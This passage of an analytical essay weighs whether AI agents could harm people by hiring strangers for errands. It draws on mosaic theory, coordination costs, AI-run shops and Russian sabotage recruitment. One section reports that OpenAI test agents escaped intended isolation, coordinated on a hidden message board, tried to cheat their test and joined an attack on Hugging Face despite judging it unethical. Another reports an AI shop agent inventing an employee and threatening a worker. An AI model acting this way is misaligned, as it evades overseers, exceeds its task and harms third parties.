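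Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government used the theory to close a whole class of deportation hearings without examining what might come out in each. The theory has also spread well beyond cases about spies and terrorists. HuffPost's *NYPD Cites Mosaic Theory, Favored By FBI And NSA, To Deny Access* describes the New York police using it to withhold budget records.

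At the time of the interview, Pozen knew of only one public records lawsuit in which the government had relied on the theory and lost. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on searches that the FBI conducts without promptly telling the person concerned. The government argued that its adversaries could use the figures to learn how to avoid such searches. The court assessed this argument itself, found it implausible, and ordered the release. Pozen thought other courts should do the same, respecting official expertise while still testing the government's claims.

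Lawyers have since used the mosaic theory against the government. In *United States v. Maynard*, a court held that tracking a man's car by GPS for nearly a month could reveal the whole pattern of his life, even though any single journey revealed little. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* argues that if the theory justifies official secrecy, it should also protect private individuals. The legal scholar Orin Kerr raises the awkward question of how a court should decide when enough pieces have accumulated to make a mosaic. A marketplace would face the same question if a client hired a different stranger each day to note whether a certain car was on a certain street.

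The claim that harmless errands can add up to any outcome has the weakness Pozen identified. Nobody can refute it in general, and a marketplace that took it literally would have to refuse every job. The claim becomes testable when someone names the outcome and lists every step, including the last one.

### Which outcomes need someone who knows?

In Krook's most alarming example, an AI agent prepares a terrorist attack by hiring different people for separate errands, which include buying a backpack, renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal, and none of the workers would know about the plan. But after the errands are finished, somebody still has to make a weapon and use it, and that person would almost certainly know that this was not an ordinary errand. In another of his examples, hired people rent a van and teach the organiser to pick locks, but the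 organiser robs the bank in person.

In *Saunders and Archer*, a husband poisoned an apple out of his wife's sight, and she gave it to their daughter without knowing it would kill her. Organisers can hide a harmful step from the people who act later, as he did, but someone still has to carry it out.

| Outcome | Steps that ordinary workers could think harmless | Step that is hard to mistake |
|---|---|---|
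| A price survey or a map | All of them | None |
| A record of one person's movements | Single observations in public places | Often none |
| A social media account that looks popular | Following it, commenting on it | None that most workers would think serious |
| A job held under a false identity | Perhaps opening an account | Posing as someone else at interviews |
| A burglary | Photographing the shop, renting a van | Breaking in |
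| An attack on a person | Buying supplies, finding out about an event | Making or using the weapon |

Outcomes made of information come closest to supporting the general claim. Each photograph or observation is useful as soon as the organiser adds it to the others, and a computer can do that. Some outcomes that depend only on the number of errands work similarly. The public library in the RentAHuman listings could easily handle a few calls about its opening hours, but seven hundred in one morning would keep other callers out. Each person hired to call could still think the question was ordinary, although the library would notice at once.

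When an outcome involves force, theft or impersonation, at least one person usually has to do something recognisably wrong. Mehta and Deshkumar sketch a plan in which one worker creates verified accounts and another uses them in a professional setting. The two never need to meet, but the second has to appear under a false name. Dividing the plan reduces the number of people who know that something is wrong, but not to zero.

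The unmistakable step may also be unmistakable only to an expert. A layperson in a laboratory or a power station might carry out a dangerous instruction that a technician would understand and refuse. But these workplaces usually restrict who may enter and what they may touch, so the layperson would first have to get past someone who understands the danger.

Some workers accept even a step that anyone would recognise as harmful, if they are paid. But the organiser can no longer draw on everyone who wants $25, and each person who declines has seen something worth reporting. In the concert example, this would raise the chance of a report on one of the ten errands from 2% to something much higher, and that is the errand for which the organiser most needs spare workers.

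## What does it take to coordinate many hired strangers?

The calculation for the street concert assumed ten people who already knew what to do and when to do it. Getting them to that point involves five tasks: finding workers, writing instructions, checking results, handling failures and putting dependent steps in order.

### How the overhead grows

Suppose 1,000 people each photograph one shop. If a human manager spends ten minutes per worker choosing an applicant, answering a question and looking at the photo, that takes 167 hours, or about $8,300 at $50 an hour. Paying the workers $25 each costs $25,000, so management adds about a third to the bill. Software that did the same work for 50 cents a worker would cost $500. All the workers can use the same instructions, but the rest of the overhead grows roughly in proportion to the number of workers.

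When errands depend on one another, any two workers might need to agree on something. There are 45 possible pairs among ten workers and 4,950 among 100. The number of pairs among *n* workers is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so doubling the workers roughly quadruples the pairs. These figures are upper limits, since few plans link every worker to every other.

Failures also spread when each errand depends on the one before. If ten people photograph separate shops and one in five fails, the organiser reposts two errands on average. If the ten errands form a chain and one in five runs late, the organiser has to warn everyone whose turn comes after each late errand, which takes nine warnings on average. With 100 errands, the averages are 20 reposts for the separate photographs and 990 warnings for the chain.

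| Work for the organiser | Effect of doubling the workers |
|---|---|
| Finding workers | Doubles, or grows faster once nearby applicants run out |
| Writing instructions | No change if the errands are identical; doubles if each is different |
| Checking results | Doubles, though checking only a sample costs less |
| Handling failures | Doubles if errands are separate; up to four times as much in a chain |
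| Ordering dependent steps | None if errands are separate; up to four times as much if all are linked |

A group of 100 workers contains 4,950 pairs who might need to talk to each other. Sending every message through one coordinator reduces this to 100 conversations. A human coordinator soon runs out of time, which is one reason large organisations have layers of managers. Software could hold all 100 conversations at once, but it would still have to work out how one worker's news affects the other 99.

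Better planning also helps. According to *Too Many Meetings* (2024), a paper on how teams schedule their coordination, even well-run meetings become too frequent as an organisation grows, but a team may need less coordination if it spends more time on planning and specification first. For hired errands, that means longer instructions, which are worth writing when many people will follow them but not when only one will.

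### Why not buy every task separately?

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because buying each task on the market has costs beyond the price of the work. The buyer has to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the seller has kept to them. Economists call these transaction costs. A firm avoids many of them by hiring an employee once and then telling that person what to do each day.

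Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, an essay for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, argue that AI agents could do much of this work at very low cost. Firms might then buy more tasks from outsiders and give fewer to employees. People could also attempt jobs that weren't worth the trouble before. When a sink breaks, an agent could diagnose the fault, find the parts, compare tradespeople and book a visit. A person would still mend the sink, but the customer wouldn't have to make the calls. The agent could also keep trying after repeated failures, because its time costs so little. The essay also cites a large study in which job seekers interviewed by an AI could end up with better outcomes than those interviewed by a person, which is some evidence that software can handle the hiring itself.

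Most of the economists' caveats apply to errands. They set aside the problem of engineering reliable agents, which they call substantial. They also distinguish an agent that misunderstands its instructions from a person who can't fully say what they want. Better models should reduce misunderstandings, but they can't supply a preference the person never expressed. For example, someone who asks for "a nice photograph of the shop" may realize only on seeing the picture that they wanted the shutters up.

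Easier communication also causes congestion. Now that AI can write a tailored application in seconds, many firms report receiving several times as many applications as in earlier years, which makes it harder to choose the right person. If agents post errands in bulk and workers use agents to apply in bulk, both sides may spend the time they saved sorting through posts and applications. Shahidi and colleagues expect some websites to respond by charging for posts or limiting them, which would undo some of the savings from using agents. They also list unverified accounts and unsettled liability as problems. These two problems make errands hard to trace and prosecute as well.

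The essay's precedent for caution is that price differences between sellers persisted on the internet, though many economists had expected easy price comparison to eliminate them. They persisted partly because sellers found new ways to make comparison difficult.

Lower transaction costs don't reduce the worker's fee or travel time, so they help most when an errand costs more to arrange than to do. This may be true of a five-minute job on the worker's own street.

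### Ten balloons in nine hours

The best-known demonstration that a small team can mobilise thousands of strangers came before modern AI. On 5 December 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, moored ten red weather balloons across the continental United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found all ten in less than nine hours.

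Pickard and colleagues (2011), the winning team, explain their payment scheme in *Time-Critical Social Mobilization*. They promised $2,000 to the first person to report a balloon's correct position, $1,000 to whoever had invited that person, and so on up the chain of invitations, halving each time. If Ann invites Ben, Ben invites Carla, and Carla spots a balloon, then Carla gets $2,000, Ben $1,000 and Ann $500. However long the chain, the payments for one balloon total less than $4,000, so the prize money covers all ten.

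The scheme gave people a reason to recruit others. If the team had paid only the finders, at $4,000 each, Ben might have kept quiet, because Carla would have been a rival. Under the MIT scheme, he could earn money from her sighting. The team paid only for results and didn't have to find the searchers, because they recruited one another.

This solved the problem of finding workers, and the other problems were fairly small. "Tell us where you see a red balloon" was all the instruction people needed, and no sighting depended on another. Checking the reports took effort because people sent in false sightings, some of them deliberately. The task also suited a crowd unusually well, since the balloons hung in plain view in daylight and one person near each of them was enough. The searchers also knew what the contest was for. An organiser with something to hide could hardly use the same method, because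 it relies on people spreading the word.

### Strangers with job titles

*Flash Organizations* (Valentine et al., 2017) describes software that hired online freelancers into roles, teams and a hierarchy for a single project. The approach was based on film crews, whose members can work together on the first day because everybody knows what a camera operator does. Members could propose changes to the structure as the work went on, much as programmers propose changes to shared code. These temporary organisations designed a product, developed software and produced a game, which crowds of online workers had not managed before. Earlier systems had divided work into tiny tasks in an order fixed in advance, which fails when nobody knows at the start what all the tasks will be.

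This is good evidence that strangers can do novel work together. But the freelancers were skilled, they worked online, and people led them. They could also talk to one another, and unlike the photographer in the burglary example, they knew what they were making.

### Millions of trips

Ride-hailing and delivery companies coordinate far more people than either experiment did. Uber counted more than 11 billion trips in 2024, including deliveries, or about 30 million a day. Software sets the price, finds a nearby driver and charges the customer's card.

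Uber handles 30 million trips a day, but each trip is independent of the others. If a driver in Lisbon gets a flat tyre, one passenger waits longer and trips in Porto are unaffected. Uber therefore has 30 million small coordination problems a day, almost all of them the same, rather than one long chain of dependent steps.

Standard tasks, such as rides and meal deliveries, are easier to coordinate. The company writes the instructions once, and experienced drivers no longer need them. Location data can confirm the result, and any nearby driver can replace another. Most failures have happened thousands of times, so the company has rules for them, such as what to do when a passenger doesn't show up or a meal arrives cold. It can pass unusual cases to its support staff.

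Suppose an organiser instead hires someone to arrange a shop window so that it looks welcoming. The instructions will leave things out because the organiser can't see it. No sensor can measure whether the window looks welcoming. If the worker leaves halfway through, the next one has to understand what the first was trying to do. If the worker finds a broken lamp in the display, no rule covers it, so somebody has to decide what to do.

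Uber's 11 billion trips are therefore little evidence of how well anyone could coordinate a plan made of odd jobs, even one with only twenty people.

### AI as the boss

Several trials have tested supervision more directly by putting an AI system in charge of staff. In 2025 Anthropic and the research company Andon Labs let a version of the AI model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, while Andon Labs employees restocked it. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the trial, reports that the agent described a conversation about restocking with an employee who did not exist. When a real employee objected, the agent threatened to look for another restocking service.

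Andon Labs went further in April 2026 with Andon Market, the San Francisco shop whose AI manager, Luna, hired its own staff. Ryan reports on the trade site RetailWire that Luna has a company card, a phone number and an email address, and that it watches the staff through security cameras. Luna gives them instructions over the messaging service Slack.

Luna has been a lenient manager. In its first four months it approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that forced the shop to close for lack of staff, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. The three employees arrived late 27 times in total, and Luna told them not to worry. It posted one person's salary in a channel that colleagues could read, and it messaged staff late at night and at weekends. When an employee asked for an advance on her wages, Luna offered to send it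 from a payment account that it didn't have. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the New York Times that Luna forgets things and that she has to "boss the boss".

In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but several people took part in the process. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, so somebody had to remind it. According to Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!*, an article in Telugu, people also asked Luna to review the worker's record and carried out the dismissal after Luna recommended it.

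Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an AI manager called Mona. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

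Mona repeatedly missed the bakery's ordering deadline, so staff bought pastries at a supermarket, according to ynet's Hebrew article *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. One employee told the Swedish press that Mona would have found it very hard to cope without someone there to fix things. In its first months the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000. Andon Labs then switched Mona from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Mona began ordering less. The choice of model matters, so these mistakes may not last.

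The businesses did function in some respects. Luna chose the stock and set the prices, and the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, Fortune reports. But two small businesses are weak evidence, and both belong to a company that benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop other than marketing Andon Labs. By August the shop had lost $62,000, although a human manager might also have lost money on a new gift shop with rent of $7,500 a month.

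The trials gave similar results on supervision. The AI managers could send instructions without difficulty, but they were much worse at noticing problems and insisting that people fix them. Employees who were in the building every day made up for this. Someone who takes a single $25 errand has little reason to correct the manager, and can just take another job if the instructions make no sense.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

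AI agents have coordinated with one another on a much larger scale. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a difficult cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to communicate, and a large group then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack. More than 50 agents had found the message board within a few hours of the first message.

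The agents soon divided up the work. The agent that had started the board was running low on computing budget and handed its work to a successor with more resources, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The successor sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to the successor. The agents also adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another.

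Even so, they duplicated work and sometimes fell into open conflict. Most of their joint projects were attempts to find a general method of cheating the test, and they never found one. METR's investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted the agents, though an agent working alone could not have done some of the experiments. On 12 July many of the agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified, and activity fell sharply.

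The attack does not show that the same agents could have directed 1,200 people. The agents ran on a small number of models and had the same test to pass, so most of them had the same goal from the start. They needed no wages, travel or sleep. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to gain information for the group, and others had the job of recruiting volunteers for this. Most realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical but joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. In the crowd-work experiments, by contrast, visible harm cut participation roughly in half.

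Communication also took the agents far less time than it would take people. A person spending one minute per message would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read everything on the board. No agent needed to read it all, but each could read and answer in seconds at any hour, and could share a working file instead of explaining how to make one.

The incident does show that agents can divide the organiser's own work among themselves. A thousand agents could each look after ten hired workers, answering their questions and checking their photographs. The agents would still have to keep their plans consistent with one another. Zhu and Cai conclude that dividing work among agents allows specialisation but also adds cost and leads to failures that affect many agents at once. They also cite comparisons suggesting that some of the reported gains from teams of agents come from using more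 computing power rather than better organisation.

### Orders from the top

Some people expect AI to let leaders run even large organisations entirely from the centre. Orders lose detail as they pass through layers of managers, whereas AI agents would do exactly what the leader wants. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has imagined chief executives saying "jump" and up to millions of agents replying "how high?"

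In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) reject the idea of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They draw on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that orders from the top are only the visible part of coordination. Much of the rest is mutual adjustment, in which people at every level keep changing what they do in response to one another.

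They also argue that organisations pursue goals that nobody can measure on one scale. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, a US job-creation agency, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. That choice is political, so more computing power doesn't settle it.

Their other objection is that AI models may handle unusual cases badly. Developers train models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations, and a model may give no sign that a case is unusual. An official can use a strange case to rethink the rule. Farrell and Shalizi cite research that found that algorithms making such decisions apply the rule they have learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence.

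The two do think AI could make many bureaucratic processes more efficient and perhaps automate some completely. They expect language models to be very good at translating between departments that use different jargon and at piecing together records from scattered offices.

Farrell and Shalizi's argument is about governments, which have many purposes. It is weak for an organiser who only wants 10,000 photographs, but stronger for the concert, where someone may have to choose between a better singer and a safer stage. Their point about unusual cases may weaken as models improve, since an agent can ask a worker to describe what they see. Farrell and Shalizi maintain, however, that every statistical model will face some version of the problem.

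Mutual adjustment is harder when the organiser hides the purpose of an errand from workers. Mona's baristas could correct its orders because they knew what the café sold and what was in the kitchen. Hired strangers can do the same only if they know what their errand is for. If the shop has sold out of the lamp an organiser wants, a worker who knows it's for a bedside table can choose another small one, but a worker who has only a model number has to ask and wait for an answer, or go home without a lamp.

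## How far have distant organisers got by hiring strangers?

The nearest precedent for an AI agent that hires strangers is a human organiser who does the same from abroad. In a well-documented case, European governments accuse Russia's intelligence services of having paid civilians to set fires, damage railways, deface monuments and photograph supply routes since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Most of the recruits are untrained, and they often have little connection to the organisers beyond a payment. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected European accusations of hybrid war in September 2026.

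An AI agent that hired strangers would lack several things a state has. A state can spend more than almost any owner would let an agent spend, and it can absorb the loss when a job fails. It can also shelter people from arrest. Two men whom Poland accuses of blowing up a railway line in November 2025 fled to Belarus, and European police can't arrest officers who give orders from Moscow. Russia's recruiters also have experience. A European official quoted by The Moscow Times (2026) said former members of the Wagner mercenary group suit the work because they "speak the same language" as possible recruits.

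Russia's motive is also unusual. Analysts think it wants to frighten people and weaken support for Ukraine, so even a botched fire can be worth paying for. Most organisers, human or AI, need a particular result. A directory publisher, for example, gets nothing from a photographer who fails to take the picture. However, an AI agent working for a hostile owner might also be used to cause disruption.

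These jobs differ from the errands in the shopfront example because someone paid to burn down a warehouse knows it is a crime, even if they don't know who is paying. The European cases are therefore better evidence about people who accept visibly harmful work than about people who never suspect anything.

### Four years of hired sabotage

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a dataset of attacks and plots in Europe that they link to Russia. It held 151 incidents from February 2022 to February 2026, according to ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026). Poland had 31, France 20, Lithuania and Germany 15 each, Britain 12 and Estonia 11. The incidents range from graffiti to parcel bombs and include plots that police stopped.

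The researchers identified 172 people who took part. About 95% had no formal role in Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive overall. Twenty-six people clearly supported the Kremlin, and all but one of them acted out of conviction, though most were willing to take payment. Forty-four had a criminal record and eleven were under 18. About half lived outside the country they attacked, travelled there for the job and left straight afterwards.

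Russia seems to have turned to outsiders partly because European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working in Europe under diplomatic cover. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports figures from the risk firm Dragonfly showing that Russian officers carried out 64% of the incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024. The number of recorded incidents has multiplied since 2022, so the switch to hired strangers didn't shrink the campaign.

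About 90% of the people in ICCT's dataset acted with at least one other person, often in a larger group. This makes the organiser's work easier, because one recruit can find the rest. Dylan Earl, a 21-year-old petty criminal in Britain, recruited four other young men, and they set fire to a London warehouse connected to a Ukrainian company. The MIT team that found the ten red balloons used the same method, paying people to bring in others. But everyone who joins a group like Earl's can also talk to the police.

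Hiring a group doesn't guarantee that the work is done well. ICCT describes two attempts in September 2024 to burn the premises of a Lithuanian firm that makes military equipment for Ukraine. The attempts involved at least six people, including an intermediary in Spain and someone who went to assess the damage. The second pair of attackers failed to set the equipment alight.

Few of these organisers managed everybody directly. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, analysed 145 low-level agents and found hierarchical networks in which each person knew only a part. Intelligence officers worked through handlers and intermediaries. Notes from Poland (2026) reports that Polish prosecutors accuse a Russian man of coordinating at least 30 operatives for Russia's Federal Security Service.

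An AI agent might fill some of those middle positions, since software can hold many conversations at once. But the Russian example suggests that an organiser might want people there, because a handler can be a recruit's old acquaintance. Some Ukrainian refugees had handlers they already knew, who had stayed in occupied territory and worked for Russian military intelligence. An AI agent would have no such history with a recruit, though it could pretend to.

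### Disposable or regular?

More than a third of the 145 agents in Schuurman's figures took part in several operations, and more than a quarter operated in several countries. The label "disposable agents", which journalists and researchers often use for these recruits, therefore doesn't fit them well. ICCT found that recruiters often began with a simple task for very little money, then raised both the difficulty and the pay.

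The Moscow Times opinion article *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) argues that the word also misdescribes what Russian services want. It argues that Soviet officers recruited untrained people in the hope that some would be useful for years, and that letting recruits get caught wastes effort and alerts the other side. Soviet services recruited Japanese prisoners of war in this way and sent them home. One of them, Masaji Shii, later became a linguist for US Army counterintelligence and did a lot of damage to it, while another worked for the Americans against his Soviet handlers.

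An organiser who reuses workers spends less time finding and testing them, but one arrest can then expose several operations. An AI agent that hired a different stranger for each errand would avoid that risk, though every worker would be untested. The longest-lasting precedent for managing strangers at a distance relies partly on turning them into regulars, so it is weak evidence for what one-off hires can do.

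### What a saboteur costs

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, gathered police officers, academics, journalists and policy experts in Warsaw in November 2025 to discuss how sabotage is financed. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* reports that participants described payments of a few hundred to a few thousand euros. Recruiters offered a few dollars for spraying graffiti, $400 for putting up a camera, and as much as $10,000 for the most serious crimes, including murder. One participant said that recruiters often offered Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offered people in Western Europe.

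If all 172 people in ICCT's dataset had received $10,000, the most that RUSI mentions, their fees would total $1.72 million over four years. The US Air Force paid Premise $1.4 million in 2019 alone. People who took part repeatedly may have been paid more than once, and the total leaves out handlers, travel, materials and anyone who was never identified. But even several times that amount would be small for a state, and a fairly modest company could afford it.

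Many recruits received less than the organisers had promised. The teenager convicted of setting fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in 2024 expected €10,000 and got a used car. Earl's handlers reportedly reduced his £9,000 fee because he had started the fire without waiting for final confirmation.

The fees are low partly because the recruits carry most of the risk. They go to prison if the police catch them, and a buyer hiding abroad doesn't have to compensate them. Those who accept €500 for a serious crime may be desperate, underestimate the danger or not understand the job. ICCT describes teenage refugees without a stable income, and older people who were unemployed or in debt. Some people in that position will accept such fees, but a listing open to everyone might need to offer much more.

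Recruits have also sought out the work despite low pay. ICCT lists Earl's group among those who approached Russian intelligence themselves, although The Moscow Times reports that Earl was recruited through Telegram channels linked to Wagner. If ICCT is right, an organiser with a reputation, even a bad one, can get applicants without advertising every job.

### Many incidents, limited damage

ICCT and GLOBSEC's 2025 report covered 110 incidents up to July 2025. Perpetrators carried out 89, and the authorities foiled 21, or 19% (Vlasenko, 2025, *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe*). The researchers think the number of foiled plots is much higher, since intelligence services don't always announce them. If the true number were three times as high, the authorities would have foiled 41% of the plots. The attacks that were carried out also didn't necessarily do much damage.

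The campaign has nevertheless continued. Incidents rose by 16% in the 12 months to September 2026, and the use of arson and explosives roughly doubled, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026), which describes a paper by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute. Some recruits have also become more capable, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals* (2026), which describes the same paper.

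The same IISS paper concludes that the campaign has failed in its strategic purpose. European military aid to Ukraine continues, and European defence spending rose by 12.6% in 2025. Governments had other reasons to spend more, so the rise can't be attributed to sabotage, but there is no sign that sabotage reduced spending.

RUSI's participants said that even failed attacks spread fear, use up police time and show the organisers how quickly the authorities react. In RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), Kinga Redlowska, an expert at the think tank, adds that Europe was slow to recognise the incidents as parts of one campaign. Local police treated fires as isolated cases, and courts often convicted people only of arson.

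Some small acts did have large consequences. After parcels sent from Lithuania exploded at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham in 2024, cargo companies and aviation authorities changed their security procedures. After the railway explosion, Poland deployed thousands of soldiers and closed the last Russian consulate in the country. In Paris, two Moldovans painted dozens of Stars of David on buildings at the request of somebody abroad, and more than a thousand Russian-linked bots then spread the pictures to a much larger audience online.

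The IISS and RUSI assessments are compatible, because the IISS assessment concerns whether Europe changed its policy and the RUSI one concerns whether Europe was harmed. RUSI's is harder to test. If a successful attack serves the organiser by doing damage and a failed one by causing alarm, no outcome counts against the campaign. A test would have to measure the alarm, for example through opinion polls or police overtime, and compare it with what would have happened without the campaign.

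Hired strangers haven't so far managed anything like the arson attack on power cables in Berlin in January 2026, which cut off about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses, some of them for several days. A left-wing extremist group claimed the attack, according to BfV's *Sicherheitshinweis fuer die Wirtschaft* (2026), a notice that Germany's domestic intelligence service sent to companies. A few people can cause serious disruption with a single act, but this group chose its own target and believed in what it was doing. Someone hired for a few hundred euros may have neither the knowledge nor the commitment.

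This comparison doesn't show how much damage hired people could do in future. IISS warns that an attack with mass casualties is possible, and Dragonfly's Henry Wilkinson told Newsweek that he sees growing signs of lethal intent. One mass-casualty attack would change the conclusion that the damage over four years has been mostly limited.

Arrests have hurt the recruits more than the organisers. IISS expects arrests to disrupt networks but not to deter the Russian officers in charge. An AI agent's owner would be similarly protected only if they were equally hard to reach. Investigators can also trace payments. RUSI describes a case in which three saboteurs had each received about $1,000 from the same cryptocurrency wallet, a link that might have helped to identify others. But authorities usually find such wallets only after they have arrested somebody, and by then the attack has often happened.

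### Laptop hosts and money carriers

Distant organisers have also used locals to make money. North Korean computer specialists have taken remote jobs at American companies under false identities, and the US Justice Department has prosecuted Americans who helped them. The specialist can do the work from abroad, but the employer expects its laptop to be at an American address, so somebody in the United States has to host it.

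The host needs little skill and does a tiny share of the work, but the job can't be done without one. An AI agent that tried to hold an office job under a false identity might need a host for the same reason. One person can look after many laptops, so the organiser needs only a few locals. This also means that arresting one host can end many jobs at once, much as closing a marketplace account can stop every errand posted through it.

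Online bank theft similarly depends on people. A thief with a stolen password can order a transfer, but the bank can trace and reverse it. To keep the money, the thief needs somebody, known as a money mule, to receive it and send it on in a form that the bank can't recover. In 2012 two researchers, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, concluded that thieves had far fewer mules than they could use, and that this shortage, rather than the supply of stolen passwords, limited the thefts.

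Suppose a gang has 10,000 stolen passwords and 50 money mules, and each mule can move one transfer before the bank closes their account. The gang can commit only 50 thefts. It could double that by finding 50 more mules, but not by stealing more passwords. The number of passwords is therefore a poor guide to how much the gang can steal.

Karnofsky's several hundred million AI copies, like the stolen passwords, would be limited by the supply of people, so they would help only if they were also better at finding and keeping people. Florêncio and Herley's finding is from 2012, and cryptocurrency now lets an organiser pay someone abroad without using a bank. But the problem remains. RUSI's interviewees thought the most vulnerable point in the financing of sabotage was the exchange of cryptocurrency for cash, which often depends on a person at a cash desk.

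The thefts and the false jobs also show that a business can be profitable despite a bottleneck, since a thief with 50 mules still commits 50 thefts.

### The cases nobody finds

The sabotage figures depend on what investigators discover, and many cases become public only when an investigation ends. ICCT added 41 incidents to its dataset between its two reports, and 29 of them were old ones that had only just come to light. Twenty dated from 2024, eight from early 2025 and one from 2023.

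The most recent months therefore tend to look quieter than they were. Small Wars Journal (2025) reported that one analyst counted only four Russian sabotage incidents or attempts in the first half of 2025, after a peak in 2024, and IISS also saw a decline at the time. ICCT later added some missing incidents, but it added even more for 2024, so the decline remains. Small Wars Journal also cautions that it is hard to prove whether Western countermeasures caused a fall.

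Germany shows how far apart the counts can be.

| What the count covers in Germany | Period | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that ICCT links to Russia | February 2022 to February 2026 | 15 |
| Suspected sabotage, whoever was responsible | 2025 | about 320 |
| Sabotage offences against transport | 2025 | 93 |
| Acting as an agent for sabotage, on a foreign power's orders | 2025 | 12 |
| Suspected sabotage, whoever was responsible | January to August 2026 | 165 |

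Clean Energy Wire's *German police records hundreds of sabotage acts against critical infrastructure including energy* (2026) reports 321 suspected cases in Germany in 2025, some of which investigators have linked to Russia. ICCT's 15 German incidents would be under 5% of that total even if all of them had happened in 2025. ICCT notes that the authorities rarely identify the perpetrators of suspected cases.

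Russia did not necessarily order the rest. German extremists also attack infrastructure, as the Berlin fire showed, and the domestic intelligence service says that left-wing groups cause many millions of euros of damage this way every year. German security agencies suspect Russia in many of the 2026 cases, according to UNN's *In Germany, 165 suspected acts of sabotage have been investigated* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Bundeskriminalamt meldet mehr Sabotage gegen Verkehrswege* reports that the offence requiring a foreign power's order, which is the firmest evidence in the police figures, appeared for the first time in 2025. The number of hired saboteurs in Germany is probably between the 12 and the 320, which is too wide a range to support any claim about success rates.

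RUSI found that states on NATO's eastern edge blame Russia more often and more quickly than many in Western Europe. ICCT sees Poland's place at the top of its list as a strong sign that Russia chooses its targets by their support for Ukraine. Poland may rank first partly because its officials are more willing to blame Russia, although France, a western country, ranks second.

The selection also affects the picture of the recruits. Careless people are easier to catch, so a dataset of identified perpetrators will contain too many amateurs. Riskier jobs and larger groups attract more police attention, which could inflate the share who acted with others (90%). People under arrest may think it wiser to say they needed money than to say they admire the Kremlin. A dataset of known cases can't show who today's undetected Masaji Shii might be, the question posed in The Moscow Times' opinion article.

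The published figures also leave out the people who refused and the plans that organisers dropped because nobody would take the job, so they give no equivalent of a fill rate. The 172 people who agreed would suggest a small supply of willing saboteurs if recruiters approached a thousand people, but an alarming one if they approached 200. The figures also don't show how many refusals led to a report, which the arithmetic for the street concert depended on.

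Harmless-looking errands are the least likely to appear in any of these counts. RUSI's definition of sabotage includes photographing infrastructure and carrying packages when these acts support a hostile plan, but the police have to find the plan before they can count the errand. Someone who was paid €20 to photograph a bridge and heard nothing more may not be in any file. This kind of errand would also be the easiest for an AI agent to order.

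## What changes when the intermediaries are automated too?

Photographers, marketplace staff and bank clerks can all question an errand. As companies give more of the work these people do to software, and a little of it to machines, fewer people are left who might stop a harmful errand. But software can also check orders that nobody has time to read.

### Where people still do the work

An errand bought from a large delivery or errand company passes through about six jobs, and automation has reached them unevenly.

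| Job | Who does it now | What a person doing it might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the order | Mostly software | An odd request |
| Choosing and sending a worker | Software at ride-hailing and delivery apps, the customer on RentAHuman | Several strangers going to the same address |
| Answering questions | Software first, staff for difficult cases | A customer who avoids a question |
| Reviewing payments for fraud | Software, with staff checking some doubtful cases | One card paying for several accounts |
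| Driving | Mostly people, with driverless taxis in some cities | A passenger's luggage or behaviour |
| Handing over the parcel | Mostly people | Who opens the door |

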